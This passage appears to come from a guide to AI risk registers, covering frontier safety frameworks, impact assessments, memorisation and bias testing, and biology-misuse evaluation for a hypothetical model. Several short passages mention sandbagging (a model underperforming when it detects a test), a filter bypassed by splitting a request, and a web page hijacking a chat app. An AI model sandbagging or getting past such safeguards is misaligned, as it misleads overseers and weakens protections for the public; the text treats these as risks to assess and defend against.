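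OpenAI now has a second list of risks for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May to show how the company's practices fit the Californian and EU rules, adopts the Code's four specified risks. It also sets a much lower bar for severity, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe under the legal framework but not under the company's own. Harmful manipulation appears only on the legal list. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

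Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier policy in April 2026, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the framework, Meta first names a catastrophic outcome, then writes *threat scenarios* that could lead to it, and then works out which capabilities a model would need for each scenario and tests for them. Its four conditions for including an outcome closely match OpenAI's, except that they omit "measurable". But Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate, so the conditions still require measurability indirectly.

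One of Meta's outcomes is very close to R1. It covers large-scale financial loss from scams in which AI chooses the victims, writes to them, wins their trust or moves the money, and Meta files it under cybersecurity. It has no obvious place in OpenAI's three tracked areas. The two companies use nearly the same conditions but reached different answers about fraud, which suggests that the conditions leave a good deal to judgement.

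For loss of control, Meta tracks the failure of two safeguards, the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it in use. Meta reasons that many disasters would involve one of these failures. It doesn't try to list the possible harms, many of which it considers unforeseeable. Tracking safeguards is a clever way to describe a risk when nobody can describe the harm, but it would miss any disaster that involves neither failure.

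The process in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (June 2026) closely follows Measure 2.1 and covers the same four specified risks. For misuse, xAI looks for the critical steps that hold a malicious person back in each major scenario and applies several layers of safeguards to them. In R1, one such step might be keeping up thousands of separate conversations, which used to take a large staff. Getting the money out may be harder still, but that happens at a bank, where Tern 2's developer can't add safeguards. The method directs effort to where it should matter most, but it depends on knowing which steps are hard, and these can change as models become more capable.

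### Risks that the lists miss

All these methods favour risks that somebody can already name. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable things that might go wrong, so a likely and terrible danger could fail to qualify because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Gradual harms can also fail to qualify. R4 would not meet OpenAI's conditions because the harm from unfair rankings builds up over many small decisions, none of them a catastrophe. Meta acknowledges that some serious harms unfold slowly, and leaves them to other processes in the company. That is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes, but a developer that used the same conditions for its whole register would have to leave out half the entries.

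When the MIT repository came out in 2024, even the most thorough of the lists behind it lacked about 30% of the risks found across all of them, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. This figure covers only risks that someone had already written down, so it doesn't measure how many everyone missed. The repository has since more than doubled from about 770 entries, but not all of that growth comes from new dangers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that one of the lists added that December was a British government paper from 2023.

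The usual reply is that a list can be updated. In open-ended red-teaming, testers search for failures without a list of expected ones, and what they find can become a new entry. F3, in which a web page took over Tern 2's chat app, should lead to one. Incidents can also lead to new entries. The Code of Practice requires signatories to consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, when they compile their candidate risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs a tracker that sorts reported incidents by risk domain, so Tern 2's developer could look up real frauds before settling the wording of R1.

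This answers only part of the objection. Incident review begins only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt, which is too late for the worst risks. It also needs good records, and the Code warns that the information leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of it. Even when testers discover a new risk, a rule that admits only measurable risks can exclude it.

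That is why it matters to track important risks before anyone can measure them, as Barrett and colleagues advise. OpenAI does a version of this with its *Research Categories*, which hold capabilities that don't yet meet its five conditions. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI commits to working on better measurements for these categories and lists a possible response for each. For sandbagging, it would either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

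A register entry without a score can follow the same pattern. It should give the reason for the blank, the research that might fill it, and what the developer will do in the meantime. The reason matters most, because a blank can also mean that nobody has tried to score the risk. R4 is blank for this reason. Testers could compare how Tern 2 ranks equally qualified applicants, but no one has asked them to yet.

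## Running an impact assessment, with privacy and bias as the cases

An impact assessment would normally be the first step in filling the blanks in R4, the entry on job applicants. Suppose a supermarket chain wants a tool built on Tern 2 to shortlist applicants for jobs in its shops. The chain has to work out how the tool could affect those applicants. Tern 2's developer has a harder task because it has to consider every other customer as well.

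### The procedure in ISO/IEC 42005

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) gives the most general procedure. It offers advice but sets no requirements, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can follow it.

An organisation first decides when it needs an assessment. The standard's final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, allows a short initial assessment to identify high-risk systems, so that only those get the full one. An organisation that does this should document what counts as high-risk. The draft also lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, such as new users, new data, different performance, a new location or a new law, and it recommends reassessing before making the change. This is difficult for the supermarket because the biggest change will probably be an update to Tern 2,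 and the developer decides when that happens. The supermarket would need a contract that guarantees advance notice.

The organisation then defines its own role and the scope of the assessment, which can be a whole system or one component. The supermarket might cover the shortlisting tool and the screen where recruiters see its results, but not how the developer trained Tern 2. The organisation also assigns responsibilities, including who will talk to people outside the project, such as labour representatives.

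It then sets thresholds for *sensitive uses*, which can significantly harm people, and for *restricted uses*, which are subject to limits in laws, company policies or contracts. Shortlisting is clearly sensitive, since it affects who gets a job. It's best to set the thresholds before anyone has a result to defend.

The assessment then describes the system's intended and unintended uses. It also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning unintended use that results from the predictable behaviour of the intended users. For example, the chain bought the tool to help managers read every application, but a store manager with 300 applications and ten minutes might read only the top five. The criminals in R1 aren't intended users, so fraud needs a separate misuse assessment.

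The list of affected people starts with those the system affects directly, here applicants and recruiters. It might also include current staff and the job centres that send applicants. The draft's definition of an interested party also covers people who only believe that a decision affects them, so an applicant who suspects that a machine rejected her counts even if a manager made the decision.

The organisation works out how the system could benefit or harm these people, including when it fails, and which measures would address the harms. Assessing each group separately helps because a combined assessment can make the time the supermarket saves appear to outweigh the errors, even though applicants bear the errors and get little of the saved time.

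The written record also covers the data, the model, and the places and languages of use. The supermarket can describe its shops but will need the developer's help with the data and the model. The organisation then analyses the results, reports them, obtains approval, and keeps monitoring the system. ISO (2025) recommends carrying out assessments throughout a system's life, from design to use, and updating them as needed.

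### Three other assessments, and who must do them

Microsoft has its own impact assessment template. EU law requires some organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35 of the GDPR, and some to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 of the AI Act.

| Assessment | Who does it | When | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Throughout the system's life | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society |
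| Microsoft's template | Microsoft's teams, and anyone else who wants to use it | Before development, then at least yearly and before each new use or release stage | Benefits and harms to each group, for each intended use |
| DPIA | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, where this probably puts people at high risk | Before they start using the data | Whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and the risks to people's rights |
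| FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Harms to the affected groups, human oversight, and complaints |

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is the most practical of the four for a product team. The team lists the system's intended uses and answers the same eight sets of questions for each one, including how complex the task is and whether a person must approve the result. The team also lists unsupported uses, known limitations and predictable failures. A use is sensitive if it affects someone's legal position or life opportunities, risks significant physical or psychological injury, or threatens human rights. The supermarket's tool is a sensitive use because it affects employment, which the template counts as a life opportunity.

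Companies rarely publish completed assessments. One public example, released under New Zealand's Official Information Act, is the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, in which the government agency Callaghan Innovation used Microsoft's template to assess a chatbot. The agency planned to start with a public pilot on its website. It listed spoken English for the first version and fluent spoken Māori as a future possibility. Recording this is useful because it shows who will get worse service in the meantime.

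The GDPR doesn't prescribe a format for a DPIA, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, has drafted a common template. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, the public consultation on the draft closed on 9 June 2026, and a final version will follow.

The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has one table for harms that arise when a system works as designed and another for harms from accidents, attacks and malfunctions. R4 belongs in the first table because a hiring tool can work as designed and still treat people unfairly. R3, the leak of personal data, belongs in the second. Having a separate table for normal operation helps because engineers tend to look for things that break.

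The EDPB's form ends with the organisation rejecting the plan, approving it, approving it on conditions, or consulting the data-protection authority. If the remaining risk is high and the organisation wants to go ahead, it must consult the authority. The form also has a note that a very severe harm can make a risk unacceptable even if the harm is unlikely.

Fewer organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six elements: how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it could affect, the specific harms to them, the human oversight, and what the organisation will do if the harms occur. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority, and the AI Office must supply a questionnaire for this. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from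 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, describes a five-phase process and is written mainly for public authorities.

The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. A public hospital that bought the tool would have to do a FRIA, but a private supermarket will not, because it is not on Article 27's list. The supermarket will almost certainly need a DPIA, because the tool evaluates people automatically and the result affects whether they get work.

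The hospital could reuse parts of its DPIA in the FRIA, as the amended Article 27 allows. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi warns that this reuse could become a shortcut that reduces rights assessments to data-protection risks. In principle, a DPIA already covers all of people's rights and freedoms, including freedom from discrimination. But the minimum set of threats in the EDPB's draft includes only unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss. A hurried team could fill in those three, copy the result into the FRIA, and never compare how the tool treats different groups.

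### Assessing a model without a fixed use

Tern 2's developer cannot answer Microsoft's eight sets of questions for every product a customer might build. It can answer them for a manageable set of representative uses, limit the uses it isn't prepared to support, and give customers the information they need for their own assessments.

The representative uses should include the most common ones, which the developer can estimate from its own records, and some rarer ones where mistakes would do the most damage. Microsoft's triggers for sensitive uses are a reasonable way to find the rarer ones. For Tern 2, the list might be general questions in the chat app, customer service, programming, health advice and hiring. Selecting by volume alone would probably leave out hiring, since a supermarket's shortlists are a tiny share of all requests.

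The developer can then run a realistic version of each use. For hiring, it could write job adverts and CVs, ask Tern 2 to rank the applicants, and compare the rankings. The result would only roughly apply to the supermarket, because it will write its own instructions and have different applicants.

Usage limits reduce what the developer has to assess. The developer could ban automatic rejection and require a person to read each application. But a limit in a contract lowers the risk only if customers obey it, and the developer may be unable to check whether they do. It can see requests to rank CVs, but not whether a manager read the lowest-ranked ones.

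Customers need to know which uses, languages and model version the developer tested, what went wrong, and which problems it didn't look for. The supermarket would learn little from "we tested for bias", but it could see from "we tested English CVs for office jobs" that the developer hadn't tested shop jobs or applicants who write in Polish. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must also agree in writing on the information, access and help that the supplier will give, under the text from the Council of the European Union (2026). Article 26(9) of the Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, will require users of high-risk systems to draw on the provider's information when they carry out a DPIA.

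Limits on use can, however, reduce the information customers receive. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help it and explain known limitations and failures, unless the provider clearly ruled out such a change beforehand. A blanket ban is therefore less work for the chat app's developer than an explanation. If a customer ignored the ban and used the app for hiring, there would be neither an effective limit nor an explanation of known failures.

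### Privacy and what a model memorises

*Memorisation* means that a model can reproduce parts of its training data, exactly or almost exactly. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict that data, which makes some passages recoverable even though the model doesn't store the text in a file. Passages that appear many times in the data are the most likely to be reproduced, and larger models generally memorise more.

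*Extraction* is the recovery of training data from a model. The standard test uses passages that testers know were in the training data. Testers give the model the beginning of each passage, perhaps 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. The extraction rate is the share of passages for which it does. A developer can run this test easily because it has the training data, while outsiders usually have to guess what was in it.

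Another test uses a planted secret. Before training, the developer adds an invented phone number to the data. Afterwards, it fixes the first digits, takes all one million possible six-digit endings, and ranks them by the probability that the model gives to each. The result is a score called *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

If the planted number ranks first out of a million, its exposure is about 20. A number that was not in the training data would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. This test can detect memorisation even if the model never gives the number in conversation. That matters because training a model to refuse requests for such numbers may hide what it has memorised without removing it.

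How often testers ask also makes a large difference. If a model gives a real phone number in 1% of its answers to a certain question, a tester who asks once will probably not see it, while one who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If testers ask about 1,000 randomly chosen people from the training data and get no correct numbers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In data covering a million people, that would be 3,000 people.

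These measurements have legal consequences because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it passes two tests. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both tests take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

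The EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant" and leaves national authorities to decide case by case. They would look at the developer's documents on how it limited the personal data it collected, made people harder to identify, prevented extraction and tested the model against attacks. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, authorities also consider whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer new information. Tern 1 would have trouble passing because it gave out a private person's phone number (F2). For Tern 2, the developer would first have to test M3, the removal of personal details from the training data.

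If Tern 2 isn't anonymous, the EDPB would also expect the supermarket to assess whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found a violation. The greater the risk from the supermarket's own use, the more detailed this check should be. The GDPR would apply to the supermarket even if the model were anonymous, because the tool processes applicants' CVs, which are personal data.

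*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) sets out a method for managing the wider range of privacy risks in language models. The EDPB commissioned the report at the request of Croatia's data-protection authority, but the views in it are the author's and not necessarily the EDPB's. The report applies the representative-use approach to three cases: a chatbot for customers, a system that monitors students' progress, and an assistant that manages travel and schedules. This approach makes sense for privacy because the sensitive information differs so much between uses. A leak from the student system could reveal someone's school record, while a leak from the travel assistant could reveal when their house is empty. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the report also recommends audits, incident response plans, and regularly updated risk registers.

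### What bias tests measure

Many published bias tests consist of short, artificial questions. In BBQ, a widely used benchmark, a model might read that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi with a phone, and then be asked which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct reply is that nobody can tell. The bias score reflects how often the model picks the stereotyped answer instead.

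Microsoft's template has three separate fairness goals, covering quality of service for different groups, allocation of opportunities such as jobs, and stereotyping and demeaning content. BBQ measures stereotyping, whereas R4 is about allocation. A model could avoid every stereotype about older workers in BBQ and still rank older applicants lower because their CVs are longer or their qualifications have old-fashioned names.

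Name-swapping tests come closer to testing for R4. Testers submit the same CV twice, changing only the name to suggest a different sex or ethnicity, and compare the rankings. If the ranking changes consistently, the name caused it. But real applicants from different groups may also differ in which schools they attended, where they live or whether they took time off to raise children, and a tool could penalise any of these differences while ignoring names.

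Results also depend on the employer's instructions, the language of the CVs, and how many people make the shortlist. A developer's test cannot show whether the supermarket's tool harms anyone, so someone has to measure its effect on the supermarket's own applicants.

### Working through R4

Suppose the supermarket finds that its tool recommends 45% of applicants from one ethnic group, A, and 36% from another, B. The usual comparison divides the lower rate by the higher one:

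0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.80

Under US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool's ratio is exactly 0.80, so it just passes. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. EU discrimination law has no fixed ratio.

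The ratio shows that the tool recommended members of group B less often, by 9 people in every 100. How confident we can be that the gap would persist depends on the number of applicants. With 100 people in each group, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five if the tool had the same underlying recommendation rate for both. At that size, one fewer recommendation in group B would also lower the ratio to 0.78, changing a pass to a fail. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

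Even a large sample would not show that the tool treats equally qualified people differently, which is what R4 describes. Here are two ways to get exactly the same rates, assuming that the tool never recommends an unqualified person:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** share of applicants who are qualified | 50% | 40% |
| Share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends | 90% | 90% |
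| Overall recommendation rate | 45% | 36% |
| **Case 2:** share of applicants who are qualified | 50% | 50% |
| Share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends | 90% | 72% |
| Overall recommendation rate | 45% | 36% |

Only case 2 is the harm in R4. In case 1, the tool treats qualified people from both groups alike, though the supermarket should still look at what "qualified" means. If it means two years of shop work, and shops used to turn away people from group B, the requirement itself passes on the old discrimination. To find out which case applies, the supermarket has to compare how the tool ranks similarly qualified applicants from the two groups. Ideally, the people judging the qualifications don't know each applicant's group or ranking.

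A better ratio would not show that the tool is unbiased either. Two ethnic groups could have identical rates while the tool rejected most of the older women in both. The supermarket also has to check what managers do with the recommendations, because they might correct the gap or make it worse.

Measuring any of this by ethnicity requires data that the GDPR specially protects. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed organisations to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. As Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, the permission extends beyond high-risk systems to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but it doesn't oblige anyone outside the high-risk rules to test for bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The organisation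 can't pass the protected data to anyone else and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The supermarket could therefore send Tern 2's developer the overall rates but not the ethnicity of each applicant. The developer would have to rely on summaries from its customers to learn whether the same gap appears in many hiring tools.

### Putting the conclusions in the register

An assessment leads to action only if someone turns its conclusions into work. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a later format for software projects, is explicitly meant to help produce items for a team's backlog. It also includes a warning that an assessment cannot certify a system as completely safe or fair.

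For Tern 2, the developer's assessment and the supermarket's results might change the developer's register like this:

| Conclusion | Change to the register |
|---|---|
| The supermarket's tool recommended 45% of one group and 36% of another | Add a finding and link it to R4, with the number of applicants, the supermarket's instructions and the model version |
| Nobody has compared equally qualified applicants | Leave R4's score blank, give this as the reason, and set a date for the test |
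| A contract term bans automatic rejection | Add a mitigation and link it to R4, with a note that nobody has checked whether customers comply |
| No test shows that M3 worked on Tern 2 | Keep R3 open and schedule a repeat of the phone-number test |
| The tool performs worse on CVs in some languages | Add a scenario to R4, or a new entry if it needs different mitigations |
| Applicants get faster replies | No change, because a benefit belongs in the assessment |

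The supermarket needs its own register entry for its applicants, with a link to whatever the developer has told it. If its DPIA ends in conditional approval, each condition should become a task with an assigned person and a deadline. The EDPB's template has a place for the responsible team and the timeline, so this is mostly a matter of copying those details into the register.

Scores need more care, because the same word can mean different things in the two documents. In the EDPB template's table for "inherent" risk, the scores for threats from normal operation already reflect the planned safeguards, so they are closer to current risk in the NIST register format. Copying them into a field for risk without any mitigations would make the safeguards seem less effective than they are.

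Each changed entry should also link to the part of the assessment that prompted the change. When the developer replaces Tern 2, it can use these links to find the conclusions that depended on the old model and decide which to retest.

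## Assessing misuse and dual-use capability

The supermarket can study R4 by counting, because its tool ranks thousands of applicants in normal use, but counting doesn't work for R1 (fraud) or R2 (dangerous biology). Both harms require someone who sets out to cause them, and such people are rare, hide what they are doing, and change their methods when one fails.

R2 is also hard to assess because it is dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Reading requests more carefully won't always help, since a sophisticated attacker will make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

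NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, sets out a general, voluntary procedure for such risks. The latest version is a second draft from January 2025. Comments closed that March, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists NIST as still processing them.

Under this procedure, a developer starts before training by looking at what similar released models can do and how people have misused them. It then describes the likely attackers, estimates the likelihood and impact of each kind of attack, tests the model, adds safeguards, and assesses the risk that remains. The developer of Tern 2 would start by looking at Tern 1 and competitors' models.

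### Naming the actor and the step that stops them

NIST calls the description of an attacker a *threat profile*. It covers the malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. One capability can need several profiles. R2 currently has only one actor, a user without training, and the developer should at least consider the others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes four kinds:

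| Actor | Position without the model | What the model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Lacks expertise and struggles with the physical work | Gives information and help with troubleshooting |
| Organised group | Can pool skills and equipment | Gives information that the group can turn into practical ability |
| Insider | Can get past identity checks and monitoring | Gives help that the model's safeguards are less likely to stop |
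| State | Has specialists and laboratories | Adds relatively little, though a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms |

The profile should also include resources such as money, time and equipment, because testers can imitate "one person with six months and no colleagues" more easily than "a malicious actor".

The next step is to find what currently stops this person. NIST points out that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. Controls on physical materials, for example, may affect the outcome far more than anything the model knows. Suppose the developer's experts divide R2 into four broad stages and guess a lone actor's chance of getting through each one, given success at the stages before it:

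| Stage | Without the model | With a model that perfects the planning | With a model that teaches laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Obtaining materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Laboratory work | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Everything afterwards | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 0.45% | 0.5% | 2.25% |

The model that writes perfect plans barely changes the risk, while the model that teaches laboratory work, though mediocre, multiplies it by five. The numbers are invented, and real experts would disagree about all of them, but even rough guesses help the developer decide where to test. Each actor also needs a separate analysis, because the same model can help some actors more than others. A state with its own laboratories can already complete the third stage, so a model that teaches laboratory work would do little for it.

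### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what the actor could do without it. In the table, the laboratory teacher adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance that one attempt succeeds (2.25 − 0.45). That figure leaves out people who would never have tried without a model to encourage them. NIST therefore asks developers to consider how many malicious actors there may be, as well as how capable each one is.

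An attacker without Tern 2 still has search engines, textbooks and probably other companies' models, so the measured increase in risk depends on which of these the baseline includes. NIST counts existing models among the alternatives, which is reasonable because withholding a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download protects nobody. But if every developer compares its new model only with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps growing. Five releases that each raise an attacker's chances by a fifth would together multiply them by about 2.5 (1.2⁵).

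The simplest remedy is to record two comparisons in the register, one with no AI and one with the best model already available. The second is sometimes more relevant. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses it to assess what a developer's own employees, who might misuse a model before its release, would gain over the public.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Question benchmarks are the easiest evidence to gather. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the most advanced models score around 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for human experts. The gap is alarming, but a benchmark can't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the answer in a laboratory.

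Low benchmark scores are more convincing than high ones, because a model that can't answer questions about a subject is unlikely to be able to teach it. NIST therefore suggests using automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and paying for more precise tests if the results are unclear or worrying. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, for example by improving the prompts, giving the model tools or fine-tuning it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results.

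In expert probing, specialists question the model at length, as an attacker might, and judge its answers. They can discover a dangerous ability that no benchmark covers, and one good demonstration proves that it exists. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that such a demonstration doesn't establish whether the model would help non-experts in general. A specialist knows which questions to ask and spots a wrong answer immediately, whereas a beginner might follow it for weeks. Suitable specialists are also scarce, and some of the relevant knowledge is closely guarded.

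A controlled trial measures *uplift*, the improvement in what people can do with the model, by comparing participants who have it with participants who don't. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a large trial in which people with a little relevant education wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group had a search engine, another had the model, and a third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

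Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological scenarios. An assessment of only the quality of the model's answers would have missed this difference. But the trial assessed only written plans, and planning is the stage where help matters least in the hypothetical chain above.

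### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI models blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no protocols or help. They attempted five tasks, three of which made up the core of a process for producing a virus. (The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.)

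Hong and colleagues found that 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant, although the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

The main result is very uncertain because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances to a quarter or more than doubled them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, but its range also included no effect. The evidence of partial progress was more consistent. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a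 higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The records of how people used the models also include findings that a benchmark score would not have revealed. The models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who had models found them less useful by the end than they had in the second week.

The models in the trial are well over a year old. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic treats several of its later models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessments have therefore moved to a more capable actor, a well-resourced team that might use a model in place of very rare expertise. The developer of Tern 2 could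 borrow the trial's design, but it shouldn't cite the result as evidence that R2 is low.

Developers can't run new trials for every release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests repeating them only after a significant advance in capability, which is sensible if someone decides in advance what counts as significant. The trigger could be a rise of a certain size on the cheap benchmarks, and the register could list the date and version of the last trial beside R2.

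### Testing before and after safeguards

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests, so their trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. A developer needs to know both, and NIST recommends considering tests of the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the finished product.

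Suppose Tern 2 is tested only with its filter (M2) switched on, and it answers none of the dangerous questions. The developer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the filter is blocking the answers. A filter failure does no harm if the model lacks the knowledge, but if the model has it, controlling R2 depends almost entirely on a filter that testers have already bypassed by splitting up a request (F1). Testing without safeguards also shows what someone could get from the model by stealing its weights, since they could run it without the filter.

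A developer that tests a model only without safeguards can estimate its inherent risk but not its residual risk. Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, shows why the protected version needs its own tests. Someone found a way past its safeguards, which prompted US export controls, and customers lost access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence of how the classifier handles that technique, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

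The protected version can also include a second model. When a classifier detects a biology request that shouldn't reach Fable 5, the system redirects it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons too, and gives it its own protections. Testers who record "blocked" when the system redirects a request stop too early, because the user still gets an answer from Opus 5.

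Testers usually have less time than attackers, who can also learn from one another after release. NIST advises developers to compensate by making the testers' task easier, for instance by giving them extra access to the model, and to leave a *margin of safety*, a buffer between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in real use. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks, and R2 is both severe and uncertain.

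### One model with two levels of access

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it says are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough to be misused in large cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. If every customer had the same version, Anthropic would have to either give everyone those abilities or withhold them from vaccine researchers. Anthropic avoids that choice by offering two levels of access, which take into account who is asking as well as what they ask. The safeguards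 may hinder people outside the restricted fields very little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. That small gap is weak evidence of how much the safeguards hinder virologists, whose questions are most likely to trigger them.

An identity check doesn't establish what a person intends. According to the physician Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic reported five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Some such scientists might well pass an identity check. Restricting access excludes most lone amateurs but leaves the risk from insiders, people using stolen accounts and state-backed institutes, so the restricted version needs its own threat profiles.

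If Tern 2's developer released a second version for laboratories, it should give R2 a separate scenario and score for each version, because a single score would not describe either accurately. The main actor would still be the untrained user in the public version, but would be an employee of an approved customer in the laboratory version, where the important mitigations would be the approval process and usage monitoring.

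### When safeguards block too much

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had expected frustration and accepted it rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months to improve the classifier. In August, it announced an update that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in its tests. Patients could then get more help understanding their symptoms and laboratory results, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

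Attackers are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose Tern 2 receives 10 million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and about 200,000 legitimate ones. That could still be the right decision if one of the 95 might have led to an epidemic. If an update cut wrongful blocks by 85%, to 30,000, but caught only 90 harmful requests, the developer would be accepting five more dangerous answers a month in return for 170,000 useful ones. It can't judge that tradeoff without measuring both the wrongful blocks and the harmful requests missed. Anthropic gives a figure for the reduction in blocked requests, but says only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research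 content.

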